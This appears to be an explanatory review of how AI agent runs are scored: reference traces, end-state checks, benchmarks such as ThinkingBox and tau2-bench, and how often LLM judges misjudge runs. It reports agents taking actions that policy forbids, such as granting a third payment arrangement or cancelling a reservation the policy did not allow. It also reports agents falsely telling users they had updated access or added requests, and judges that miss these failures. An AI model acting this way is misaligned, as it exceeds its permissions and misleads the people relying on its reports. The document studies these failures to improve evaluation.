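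Matching parameters gives the original run 2 of 4, although the agent made only one mistake. Call 2 has the wrong dates, which makes call 3 convert 240 dollars where the reference trace has 310. In the lucky run the price happens to be 310, so call 3 matches. The number of mismatches is therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes the agent made, and the first mismatch is usually the one to look at. The shortcut run also scores 2 of 4, the same as the run that gave the user a wrong price.

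Combining methods helps, but a careless combination can reject good runs. A scorer that requires both the true cost and a perfect parameter match would reject all three faulty runs along with the good one.

### The argument over reference paths

The main argument for scoring only the output is that most tasks have several correct solutions. The four calls in the reference trace have three valid orders, because the agent can save the calendar entry at any point after it has found the hotel. A test that accepts only one exact sequence fails the other two. The number of valid orders grows quickly with the number of independent steps. Five independent lookups can be made in 120 orders.

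Companies that build agents share this view. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls checking for an exact sequence of tool calls too rigid, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not expect. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example of a brittle test that requires the agent to fetch a booking, fetch the customer's profile, change the booking and update a support ticket, in that order. An agent that reads the ticket first, or skips a profile it doesn't need, fails the test even if it does the job correctly. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against enforcing a fixed sequence on complex tasks.

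Similar problems appear in training, where a program gives each run a score, called a reward, and the model learns to get higher ones. *TIER* (2026) reports that rewards tied to one reference path fail on tasks with longer chains of tools because they penalize valid alternatives. Rewards based only on the final result also failed on those tasks because they give every kind of error the same score, so the model learns little about what to fix.

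However, this argument applies only to comparing a run with a single path, and a scorer can read the steps without doing that. Google instead suggests a judge that decides whether the chosen steps solved the problem safely, which still requires reading them. According to *DynSTEER* (2026), existing methods for scoring traces mostly rely on a single reference path, so the objection applies to much of current practice.

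Checks on the output can also be too narrow. Anthropic describes a tau2-bench task in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the expected one, but the run was scored as a failure because its end state was different.

### Milestones, end states and supported claims

A benchmark can allow different routes by requiring milestones, which are conditions that every good run must meet at some point. In ToolSandbox, whose tools change shared records, each task specifies required intermediate and final conditions, along with states or events that must not occur (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, *Prefix Executability*, 2026).

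For the hotel booking, a milestone could require that the agent obtain the price of this hotel for 12 to 14 June. The original and lucky runs miss it, and the shortcut run meets it. Adding a comparison with the true cost catches the misreported run, so the two checks together score all four runs correctly. But if the milestone instead required a call to the usual price tool, it would pass the lucky run and fail the shortcut run. The task writer therefore has to foresee which facts an agent must establish, and leave open how it does so.

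*AgentLens* (2026) builds its reference by merging several successful runs of a programming task into one graph, treating different commands with the same effect as one action. Each path through the graph is a known solution, and a new run can follow any of them. This greatly reduces the work for people, but the graph still lacks any valid route that no earlier run has taken. It could also include a lucky run, because a check of the answer would count that run as a success, just as it would the lucky hotel run.

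End-state checks accept any route to the correct result and don't rely on what the agent says it did. In Microsoft's example, a traveller asks for a quiet room away from the lifts and ice machines. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. A grader that reads the conversation might pass this run, but a script that checks the booking would fail it. The script needs to check more than that field, though. If the agent also saved the stay to the calendar twice, a script that only checked for the correct entry would miss the duplicate.

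Another approach checks whether the tool results support each claim in the answer. The script that searches for the reported cost is a simple version, and like Gurram's monitor, it passes a wrong value if a tool returned it. *ParaAgent* (2026) uses a more demanding version to train agents. An LLM judge reads the task, the tool results and the answer, then decides separately whether the results support the answer's claims and whether they contain enough evidence for the task. An honest report that the tools failed can pass the first test and fail the second.

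That second test could catch the wrong month in the hotel booking, because a price for May isn't evidence of what the stay costs in June. But the judge would have to receive the dates and detect the mismatch. A price tool may return only an amount, so the judge may need the parameters of the call as well as its result.

Some teams combine scores from several methods. *EnvFactory* (2026), also a training method, takes a weighted average of how well the calls match a reference and whether the end state is right, then subtracts a penalty for unnecessary length. With equal weights and no penalty, the original hotel run would get 0.5 for its calls and 1 for its calendar, or 0.75 overall. This partial credit gives a model something to learn from, but it is a misleading measure of whether the user got the right price, because the correct calendar entry raises the score even though the cost is wrong.

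### ThinkingBox: what 20 attempts leave behind

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) takes end-state evaluation further than most. Its benchmark, ThinkingBox, has 507 business workflows in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal support. Each has its own invented records, policy and tools, and a simulated user who gives further details only when the agent asks. After the run, a program compares the records with the correct final state. The run fails if any value is wrong or any record is missing or extra, but the agent can take any route to that state.

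In one failed run, a customer with an overdue car insurance bill asked for more time to pay. The agent verified her identity and looked up her history, which showed two payment arrangements in the past 12 months, the maximum for a customer of her type. The agent noted this in a support ticket, then granted a third arrangement anyway and marked the ticket as solved. No tool call returned an error, and what the agent told her about the new due date was true. The run failed because the correct final state contains no third arrangement.

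Li, Ko and colleagues measured how often a failed run looks like a success. They took 121,680 runs by 12 models, of which 79,853 had failed, and applied three simple tests in turn.

| Signs of success | Failed runs with these signs | Share of all failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finished normally | 67,763 | 84.9% |
| It also made a call that can change records | 64,586 | 80.9% |
| The last tool result also contained no error | 53,697 | 67.2% |

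Two thirds of the failures therefore had all three signs. The paper doesn't report how many successful runs had them, but only 41,827 runs succeeded. So at least 56% of all runs with the three signs had left the wrong records (53,697 of at most 95,524). That proportion would be lower for today's best models, because the 12 models together passed only 34% of their runs.

These tests are weak on purpose, and a closer reading of the traces would catch many of the failures. In another run, an employee wanted an upgrade from read-only access to an internal program. The tool rejected the request because he already had access of some kind, but the agent told him it had updated his access. The trace shows the rejection, but the three tests miss it if a later call succeeds or if they check only what the agent says.

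ThinkingBox puts an average of 79.9% of each model's failures under "tool usage", which shows that failed runs usually contain an unresolved problem with a tool. It doesn't show that the problem caused the failure, so it doesn't establish that most failures lie in tool execution. The label covers any failed run with a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent did not recover from. The labelling program checks for these problems first, so a run with one of them gets this label even if something else also went wrong. Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.7 tool errors per run, counting successful runs too, and 96.4% of its failures got the label.

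Running each task 20 times changes which models look best.

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved all 20 times | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 (47.5%) | 401 (79.1%) | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 (25.2%) | 462 (91.1%) | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 (45.6%) | 360 (71.0%) | 129 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 (13.4%) | 476 (93.9%) | 408 |
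| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 (7.5%) | 453 (89.3%) | 415 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average score, but Opus 5 has nearly twice as many tasks that it solves on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 also have about the same average, but Astra is more than three times as likely to solve a task on all 20 attempts. Kimi K3 solved almost every task at least once, but few of them every time. It failed every attempt on only 31 tasks, so it solved at least 75 of the 106 tasks that Opus 5 never solved. Broken tasks therefore can't explain most of Opus 5's consistent failures.

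The paper's own pass^20 scores are higher for several models, such as 30.6% for GPT-5.4. Its formula raises each task's success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts contributes 0.95^20, or 0.36, rather than zero. Some of the inconsistency comes from the simulated user, which words its messages differently on each attempt.

ThinkingBox misses the same things as tau-bench: most skipped checks, and false statements to the user in the 477 of its 507 tasks where the score doesn't depend on the agent's final message.

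The method can also fail a run over something the user never asked for. One customer wanted to know the status of her ticket about a missing parcel, and the agent found the ticket and told her. The run failed because the agent didn't also put the ticket on hold, which company policy requires while the carrier investigates. The company could fairly object to that omission.

### How far a run gets before a call fails

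Rezaeian and colleagues score whether each call in the trace could run when the agent made it. The tool must be available, the parameters must fit its schema, any conditions for using it must hold, and any earlier result the call refers to must exist. A program replays the calls in order and applies these rules without a reference trace or an LLM judge. A prefix, which is the part of a trace from the first call up to some later one, is executable only if every call in it could run.

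From this they calculate three main measures:

- First-error depth is the position of the first call that could not run. If every call could run, the depth is the number of calls plus one.
- The share of fully executable traces is the proportion of runs with no such call.
- The recovery rate is the proportion of successful runs among those that did have such a call.

If the first two calls in a five-call run work but call 3 refers to an order number that no earlier call returned, the first-error depth is 3. A five-call run with no errors would have a depth of 6. The run doesn't count as fully executable, even if the agent then finds the right order number and calls 4 and 5 work. In the recovery rate, it counts as a recovery if the task eventually succeeds and as a failure to recover if it doesn't. Another measure, the share of the run completed before the first error, is (3 − 1) / 5, or 0.4.

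These measures split final success into clean runs and runs that recovered from an invalid call. If q is the share of traces that are fully executable, s is the success rate among them, and r is the recovery rate (the success rate among the rest), then final success is qs + (1 − q)r. When Llama 4 Maverick followed a plan on 200 BFCL tasks, only 10 traces were fully executable, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190 runs, 138 also succeeded. Its final success rate was therefore 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.726, or 0.74, and 93% of its successes came after an invalid call.

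The researchers compared four versions of the agent. The first had no plan, the second wrote a plan but didn't have to follow it, and the third had to follow an unchecked plan. In the fourth, a second model checked the plan before the agent made any calls, looking for missing tools, bad parameters, unmet conditions and values that no earlier step would supply. If it found a problem, the planner revised the plan, up to a limit of five plans in total. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 on the BFCL tasks.

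| Version | Final success | Fully executable traces | Runs with an invalid call | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.61 | 0.69 | 61 | 0.00 |
| Optional plan | 0.78 | 0.78 | 44 | 0.00 |
| Unchecked plan to follow | 0.94 | 0.47 | 106 | 0.88 |
| Checked plan to follow | 0.94 | 0.94 | 12 | 0.00 |

With an unchecked plan, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 94% of tasks, but only 47% of its traces were fully executable. In about half of its successes, it had recovered from an error. Checking the plan first left the success rate at 94% but raised the share of fully executable traces to 94%. A score based only on the outcome would rate the two versions as equal.

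The recovery rate is easy to misread. It falls from 0.88 to zero when a second model checks the plan, but the zero comes from only 12 runs, and its 95% confidence interval reaches 0.24. The agent with a checked plan also needed to recover far less often. The paper doesn't explain why the agent with an unchecked plan usually recovered while the agent without a plan never did in 61 runs. Perhaps following a faulty plan produces invalid calls that are easy to repair.

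The benefit of checking the plan depends on the benchmark. On ToolSandbox, the check raised GPT-5.4's share of fully executable traces from 0.48 to 0.94, while final success fell from 0.69 to 0.63, which could be chance. On the airline and retail tasks of tau3-bench, the successor to tau2-bench, the share was 0.93 with and without the check. In a separate experiment on the same tasks, the versions with and without the check started from the same plan. With GPT-5.4 as the checker and up to five plans, the share rose by 0.006, well within the margin of error, and each task took about 41,000 more tokens and three more minutes. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans go out of date during a conversation, as the customer replies and the records change. Their design can't separate the effect of the check from that of the extra computation.

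A clean trace in this sense can still be wrong. For example, all four calls in the original hotel run worked, so its first-error depth is 5 and it counts as fully executable. A repaired run can also be clean but wrong. *One Readout, Many Repairs* (2026) counts how many repaired runs contain no rejected calls, and reports that a higher count does not by itself mean that more of the users' requests succeed.

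The measure can also penalize harmless errors heavily. In an example from Rezaeian and colleagues, an agent tries to delete a contact using a phone number where the tool needs an identifier. The tool rejects the call and changes nothing. The agent then looks up the identifier and deletes the right contact. The run still gets a first-error depth of 1, the worst possible. A rejected payment or a locked account would be more serious, so the harm from an invalid call depends on the tool.

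### Judging the steps without a reference path

An LLM judge can also read the steps and decide whether each one makes sense, without comparing them with a reference trace. *Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces one such method, TRACE. It keeps an "evidence bank", a list of every tool call so far with its parameters and result. The judge uses this list to score three things.

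For efficiency, the judge picks the smallest set of entries needed to reach the final answer. If an agent made five calls and four were enough, its efficiency is 4/5. For hallucination, the judge checks whether the evidence gathered before each step supports the thought the agent writes at that step. This definition is broad, since a true fact from the model's memory counts as a hallucination if no tool has returned it. For adaptivity, the judge gives credit if the agent acknowledges a tool's failure and tries a sensible alternative.

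The hotel agent's wrong month would not lower its efficiency score, because the answer uses the results of all four calls. Adaptivity doesn't apply, because no tool failed. The hallucination check might catch the error if the agent writes that the June stay costs 240 dollars, because that contradicts the evidence bank, where the entry for call 2 has May dates. The same would be true of the lucky run. But if the agent doesn't mention June, the judge has less reason to object.

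To test the method, Kim and colleagues took tasks with known solutions, wrote several valid traces for each, and inserted faults such as unnecessary calls and unsupported thoughts. They then compared these known faults with the labels from a judge that used the evidence bank and from a plain judge that read the whole trace. The table gives the accuracy for three of the five models they used as judges.

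| Judge | Efficiency, plain → evidence bank | Hallucination, plain → evidence bank | Adaptivity, plain → evidence bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1% → 94.6% | 89.7% → 95.2% | 98.8% → 99.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5% → 94.2% | 94.4% → 95.4% | 98.0% → 97.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7% → 70.5% | 89.6% → 93.8% | 79.0% → 85.3% |

The evidence bank helps most with efficiency. On a second set of tasks, which tested only efficiency, it helped Llama 3.1 8B a lot but made almost no difference to the larger models. The researchers inserted the faults themselves, so accuracy could be lower on mistakes that agents make on their own.

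The method does handle alternative routes well. Kim and colleagues scored sets of correct, efficient traces that differed only in the order of their calls, so every trace should have scored 100. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, their method averaged 98.7. PIPA, an earlier method that checks whether each step is consistent with the ones before it, averaged 77.3, and its scores varied much more between traces. PIPA was not designed to measure efficiency, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, but it shows that a judge can penalise valid orders even without a reference trace.

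Kim and colleagues also applied their method to agents with almost the same answer accuracy. To see how the agents reacted, they added fake tools that always returned an error. The scores below are averages over four LLM judges.

| Agent | Answer accuracy | Supported thoughts | Sensible reaction to a failed tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.8% | 97.8% | 80.6% |
| o3-mini | 52.6% | 99.4% | 62.5% |
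| Qwen 72B | 52.0% | 95.1% | 79.7% |

Answer accuracy doesn't distinguish the three models. The traces suggest that o3-mini rarely makes unsupported claims but handles tool failures worst, so it would be a poor choice for a system with unreliable tools. Step scores can also mislead on their own. Mistral 7B's thoughts were supported 99.9% of the time, more often than those of any of the three, but this was mainly because it gave up, and it answered only 1.5% of the tasks correctly.

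## How often do evaluators misjudge a run?

The success rates and failure counts so far all depend on an evaluator's verdict. An evaluator can mistakenly pass a run that failed (a false pass) or fail a run that succeeded (a false fail). To find out how often this happens, someone has to read the runs and compare their verdicts with the evaluator's.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) checked the official verdicts on 496 runs from four benchmarks. Three experts read the traces, including the tool results and any changes to stored data, and judged whether the agent had done what the user wanted. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs, or 18.5%.

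| Benchmark | What the evaluator checks | Agent | Runs | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, retail | End state and required statements | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claims in the answer, by LLM judge | MiniMax M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Calls and end state | MiniMax M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Trace and answer, by LLM judge | MiniMax M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

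The paper gives the direction of the disagreements only for tau2-bench, where eight were false fails and three were false passes. These partly cancel out, so the official score was 4.5 points too low (5 of 112), even though 9.8% of the verdicts were wrong. The paper doesn't show whether scores on the other three benchmarks are too high or too low.

The audit gives a rough estimate. It used one agent per benchmark, and another agent might trigger different faults in the evaluator. The three experts spent 89 hours in total, or 10.8 minutes per run, which is less than four minutes each if all of them read every trace. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed before settling their differences.

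### How the verdicts go wrong

BFCL v4 can fail a run over a trivial difference in state. Its evaluator compares a simulator's final state with a reference, and in a set of 50 multi-turn tasks, 20 of the 25 official failures were state mismatches. Some were real failures in which the agent left out a required action. Others differed from the reference only in punctuation or in a field irrelevant to the task. The hotel agent would fail such a test if it saved "Hotel, Boston" where the reference had "Hotel Boston". The paper doesn't report how many of the 20 were false fails.

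A wrong reference answer caused one of the false fails on tau2-bench. A customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what her other upcoming flights cost. She had two others, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly told her $708. It also made all five expected calls and left the database in the expected state. But the evaluator searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the flights she was cancelling, so the run failed. (The paper files this case under retail, although flights belong to the airline tasks.)

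The paper's example of a false pass is less convincing. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred him to a human without returning anything. The run passed because the reference also left the database unchanged, but the paper doesn't explain why the reference contains no return. If the shop's policy called for a transfer, the experts were wrong to count this pass as an error.

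Vaghasiya and colleagues name three more faults but give no worked examples. The hotel runs show two of them. An evaluator that permits only one path fails the shortcut run, and one that scores only the answer passes the lucky run. The third fault is an LLM judge that marks an unfinished task as complete. If the calendar tool fails and the agent still reports that it saved the stay, the judge may credit a calendar entry that doesn't exist.

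### One setup, 23 scores

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent 23 times on the same 95 LiveMCPBench tasks. Its score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

This variation comes partly from the agent, which acts differently each time, and partly from the evaluator. On every run, a language model writes new grading criteria for each task, and an LLM judge then applies them. The tasks have human-written reference steps, but the scorer uses them only if the model fails to produce criteria. The default judge is GPT-4.1 mini, which is weaker than the one the benchmark's paper recommends. The audit did not score the same traces repeatedly, so we can't tell how much of the variation comes from each source.

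The spread is about as wide as chance alone would produce. If each task independently had a 69.4% chance of passing, the standard deviation would be √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points, and the best and worst of 23 runs would typically be about 18 points apart. The actual gap was 18.9. Scores should vary less than they would under this assumption when an agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, as Claude Opus 5 did on Toolathlon.

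With a standard deviation of 5.4 points, two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 7.6 points about a third of the time. A five-point lead on LiveMCPBench is therefore very weak evidence that the leading model is better if each model ran only once.

### The auditors' replacement

The audit proposes a benchmark, Tool-Veritas. After each turn, programs check facts such as whether a file exists or a database record has changed. An LLM judge scores only what programs can't check, such as whether the agent communicated well, and it can't overrule a failed check. If a call fails, the agent gets a limited chance to repair it, and the benchmark records repaired successes separately.

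Tool-Veritas matched the experts' verdicts on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%), covering 70 tasks and six models. In all 19 disagreements, it failed a run that the experts had passed. This is a good result, but the experts passed 365 of the runs, so an evaluator that passed everything would have matched them 87% of the time. The tasks and most of the models also differ from those in the audit, and Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a controlled comparison. The study doesn't include a test of Tool-Veritas by anyone outside the team.

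The Tool-Veritas results also show why testing one agent per benchmark is not enough. On the same 70 tasks, the evaluator made no errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six on GPT-4o mini. Kimi K2.6 officially passed 61 tasks and GPT-4o mini passed 58, but the experts judged that each had passed 64.

### Judging without a reference

Companies that run agents for real customers usually have no reference answer, so many use an LLM judge that reads the conversation. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares such a judge with the official score on 2,160 runs of tau2-bench's airline and retail tasks. Im and a colleague then labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict. The table shows how each evaluator compares with those labels on whether the agent handled the request correctly, estimated for all 2,160 runs. The last row is calculated from the paper's figures.

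| Evaluator | Agreement with people | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official score | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Check of whether data changed when it should | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| LLM judge given the policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| LLM judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| Passing every run | 56.8% | 43.2% | 0.0% |

The official score was wrong on 18.2% of runs, close to the 18.5% in the audit, and it again produced more false fails than false passes. The LLM judge did barely better than passing every run. When it judged a run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so repeating the judging would not have exposed its errors.

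In one run, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run. Im found 11 forbidden changes of this kind among the labelled runs. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy, and passed at least 10 when it received the full conversation.

The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, wrongly passed 6 of the 11. When it was also given the policy, it caught all 11 but rejected most of the correct runs. Im also reports that a simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the data changed with whether the task called for a change. But the rule could not have missed them, because a run had to include an unexpected change to be counted among the 11.

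### Can a model find the mistake in a trace?

A judge scoring a trace has to do more than give a verdict on the whole run. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is an early test of this, built from 148 traces of research and coding agents in which people had marked 841 errors. In one coding trace, for example, the agent printed a whole file listing although its instructions limited it to 500 characters. A model has to list the errors in each trace and give the location and type of each one. The best of the eight models tested in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for only 11% of errors overall. The coding traces were too long for three of the models to process.

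A year later, Madvil, Dym and colleagues tested newer models in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026). These models did no better when they read a whole trace at once, but results improved greatly when GPT-5.4 judged one model call or tool call at a time, with further checks on the whole run.

| Judge | Place and type right, research | Place and type right, coding |
|---|---|---|
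| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace (2025) | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole trace | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole trace | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4, piece by piece | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The last row comes from the team's own product. The measure is the share of reported errors that match a marked one, which favors cautious judges because it doesn't penalize missed errors.

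TRAIL's labels also limit any judge's score, because a judge could understand an error perfectly and still fail to match the labels. Madvil and colleagues found a trace in which the agent kept calling a page-scrolling tool with malformed values. The annotators attributed the first two of these errors to the tool's step and the next two to the model's step. They also gave one skipped search two labels, "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance".

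*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets judges a simpler task, finding only the first mistake. Its benchmark, Traverse, has 1,423 traces of coding, terminal and science tasks. The table shows results for three of the six judges on the 600 coding traces, about half of which contain a mistake. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

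| Judge | Found the exact first mistake | Within three steps of it | Flagged a faulty run | Flagged a correct run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 70.6% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 82.0% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 31.7% | 17% |

GPT-5.5 flagged more than half of the correct runs as faulty, while Opus 4.6 missed two thirds of the faulty ones. On terminal tasks, the best judge found the exact mistake 32.3% of the time. On the much shorter science traces, GPT-5.5 found it 63.2% of the time.

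Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a faulty run is far easier than locating the mistake. This is true of the science traces, but the evidence is weak for the terminal and coding tasks. They measure detection by F1, which combines the share of flagged runs that are faulty with the share of faulty runs that the judge flags. The best F1 is 88.2% on terminal tasks and 69.9% on coding tasks, but a judge that flagged every run would score 85.7% and 67.5%, because most of the terminal runs and half of the coding runs are faulty.

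The researchers also trained a small model, Scout, on labelled traces and report that it locates mistakes better than the large judges. When Scout picked the best of several attempts by an agent, success on one terminal benchmark rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. The gain on a coding benchmark was only 2.4 points.

Other results from 2026 are similar. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, divided traces of web research into about 12 segments each. Models reading the whole trace found the first faulty segment 10% to 16% of the time, compared with roughly 8% for random guessing. A method that lists the agent's claims and checks the evidence for each raised this to between 20% and 24%. The same study found errors in 36.9% of successful runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found the critical step an average of 34% of the time across seven datasets, more than any method it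 was compared with.

### Judging one step at a time

Models do better when they have to label every step and get credit for each. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 traces as correct, neutral or harmful. A neutral step is a reasonable attempt that achieves little, such as opening a valid but unavailable web address. Every step that depends on an earlier mistake also counts as harmful until the agent corrects it.

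Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning on, was the best of 20 models and labelled 81.6% of steps correctly. Since most steps are correct, a judge that approved every step would score about 63%. The models often mislabelled neutral and harmful steps as correct.

The same model identified the first harmful step in 65.8% of traces, about twice the best result on Traverse's coding and terminal tasks. But Fan and colleagues used shorter traces. They also gave credit when a trace had no harmful step and the judge found none, whereas Traverse's figure covers only faulty runs. Current models are therefore useful for checking individual steps, but they can't yet reliably find where a long run went wrong.

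### Agreement on the answer, disagreement on the reason

Kaynar and colleagues measured how reliable failure labels are by having two LLM judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate the same 216 runs in two ways. When the judges compared the answer with the known truth, they agreed on 94% of runs, with a Cohen's kappa (the measure of agreement beyond chance that Gurram used) of 0.91. When they had to name the agent's behaviour, such as a retry loop or drift from the goal, they agreed on only 67%, with a kappa of 0.58.

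| What the raters decided | Raters | Study | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer was right, wrong or missing | Two LLM judges | Kaynar and colleagues | 0.91 |
| Which type of failure occurred | The same judges | Kaynar and colleagues | 0.58 |
| Which of 10 families a mistake belongs to | Two LLM judges | Rahman and colleagues | 0.66 |
| Which of 88 categories it belongs to | The same judges | Rahman and colleagues | 0.30 |
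| Whether a step was correct, neutral or harmful | Two people | Fan and colleagues | 0.77 |
| Which step was the first mistake | Two people | Rahman and colleagues | 0.73 |
| Whether the agent handled the request correctly | Two people | Im | 0.69 |
| Whether the agent followed the policy | Two people | Im | 0.31 |

Evaluators agree less when labels are finer, as the two rows on families and categories show. People also disagree about policy, as Im and the second annotator did even after meeting to align their criteria. This disagreement makes estimates of how many successes break a rule less certain, especially where a language model decided what counted as a violation.

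High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two judges can make the same mistake, and both of Kaynar and colleagues' judges come from one company. The 0.91 also depends on having the true answer, which Gurram's judges lacked. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) measured accuracy directly and found that a plain LLM judge named the right type of failure in 18% to 21% of cases, while a more structured method did so in 42% to 46%.

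### What this means for failure percentages

Claiming that some percentage of failures have a certain cause requires judging both which runs failed and why. By Im's figures, about 47% of runs officially failed, and 11.2% of all runs were false fails. So people who read the runs judged roughly one in four official failures to be successes. An analysis of failure causes would look for the agent's mistake in those runs even though the agent had completed the task.

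Labeling errors can change the percentages substantially. Suppose the true share of tool-call failures is s, and a judge mislabels a fraction a of them as reasoning failures and a fraction b of the reasoning failures as tool-call failures. The published share will then be s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b. For MCP-Atlas, the published share is 36.7%. If a and b were both 20%, the true share would be 28%. If a were 30% and b were 10%, it would be 45%. These error rates are hypothetical, but they are not extreme for judges with a kappa near 0.6.

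Comparisons between models are safer only if the judge makes the same errors on each model, which it did not for Tool-Veritas. Broad failure categories are also more reliable than narrow ones. For example, the MCP-Atlas results support the conclusion that agents fail in both their tool calls and their use of the results, but not that faulty synthesis (12.0% of failures) is more common than missing tool calls (10.5%).
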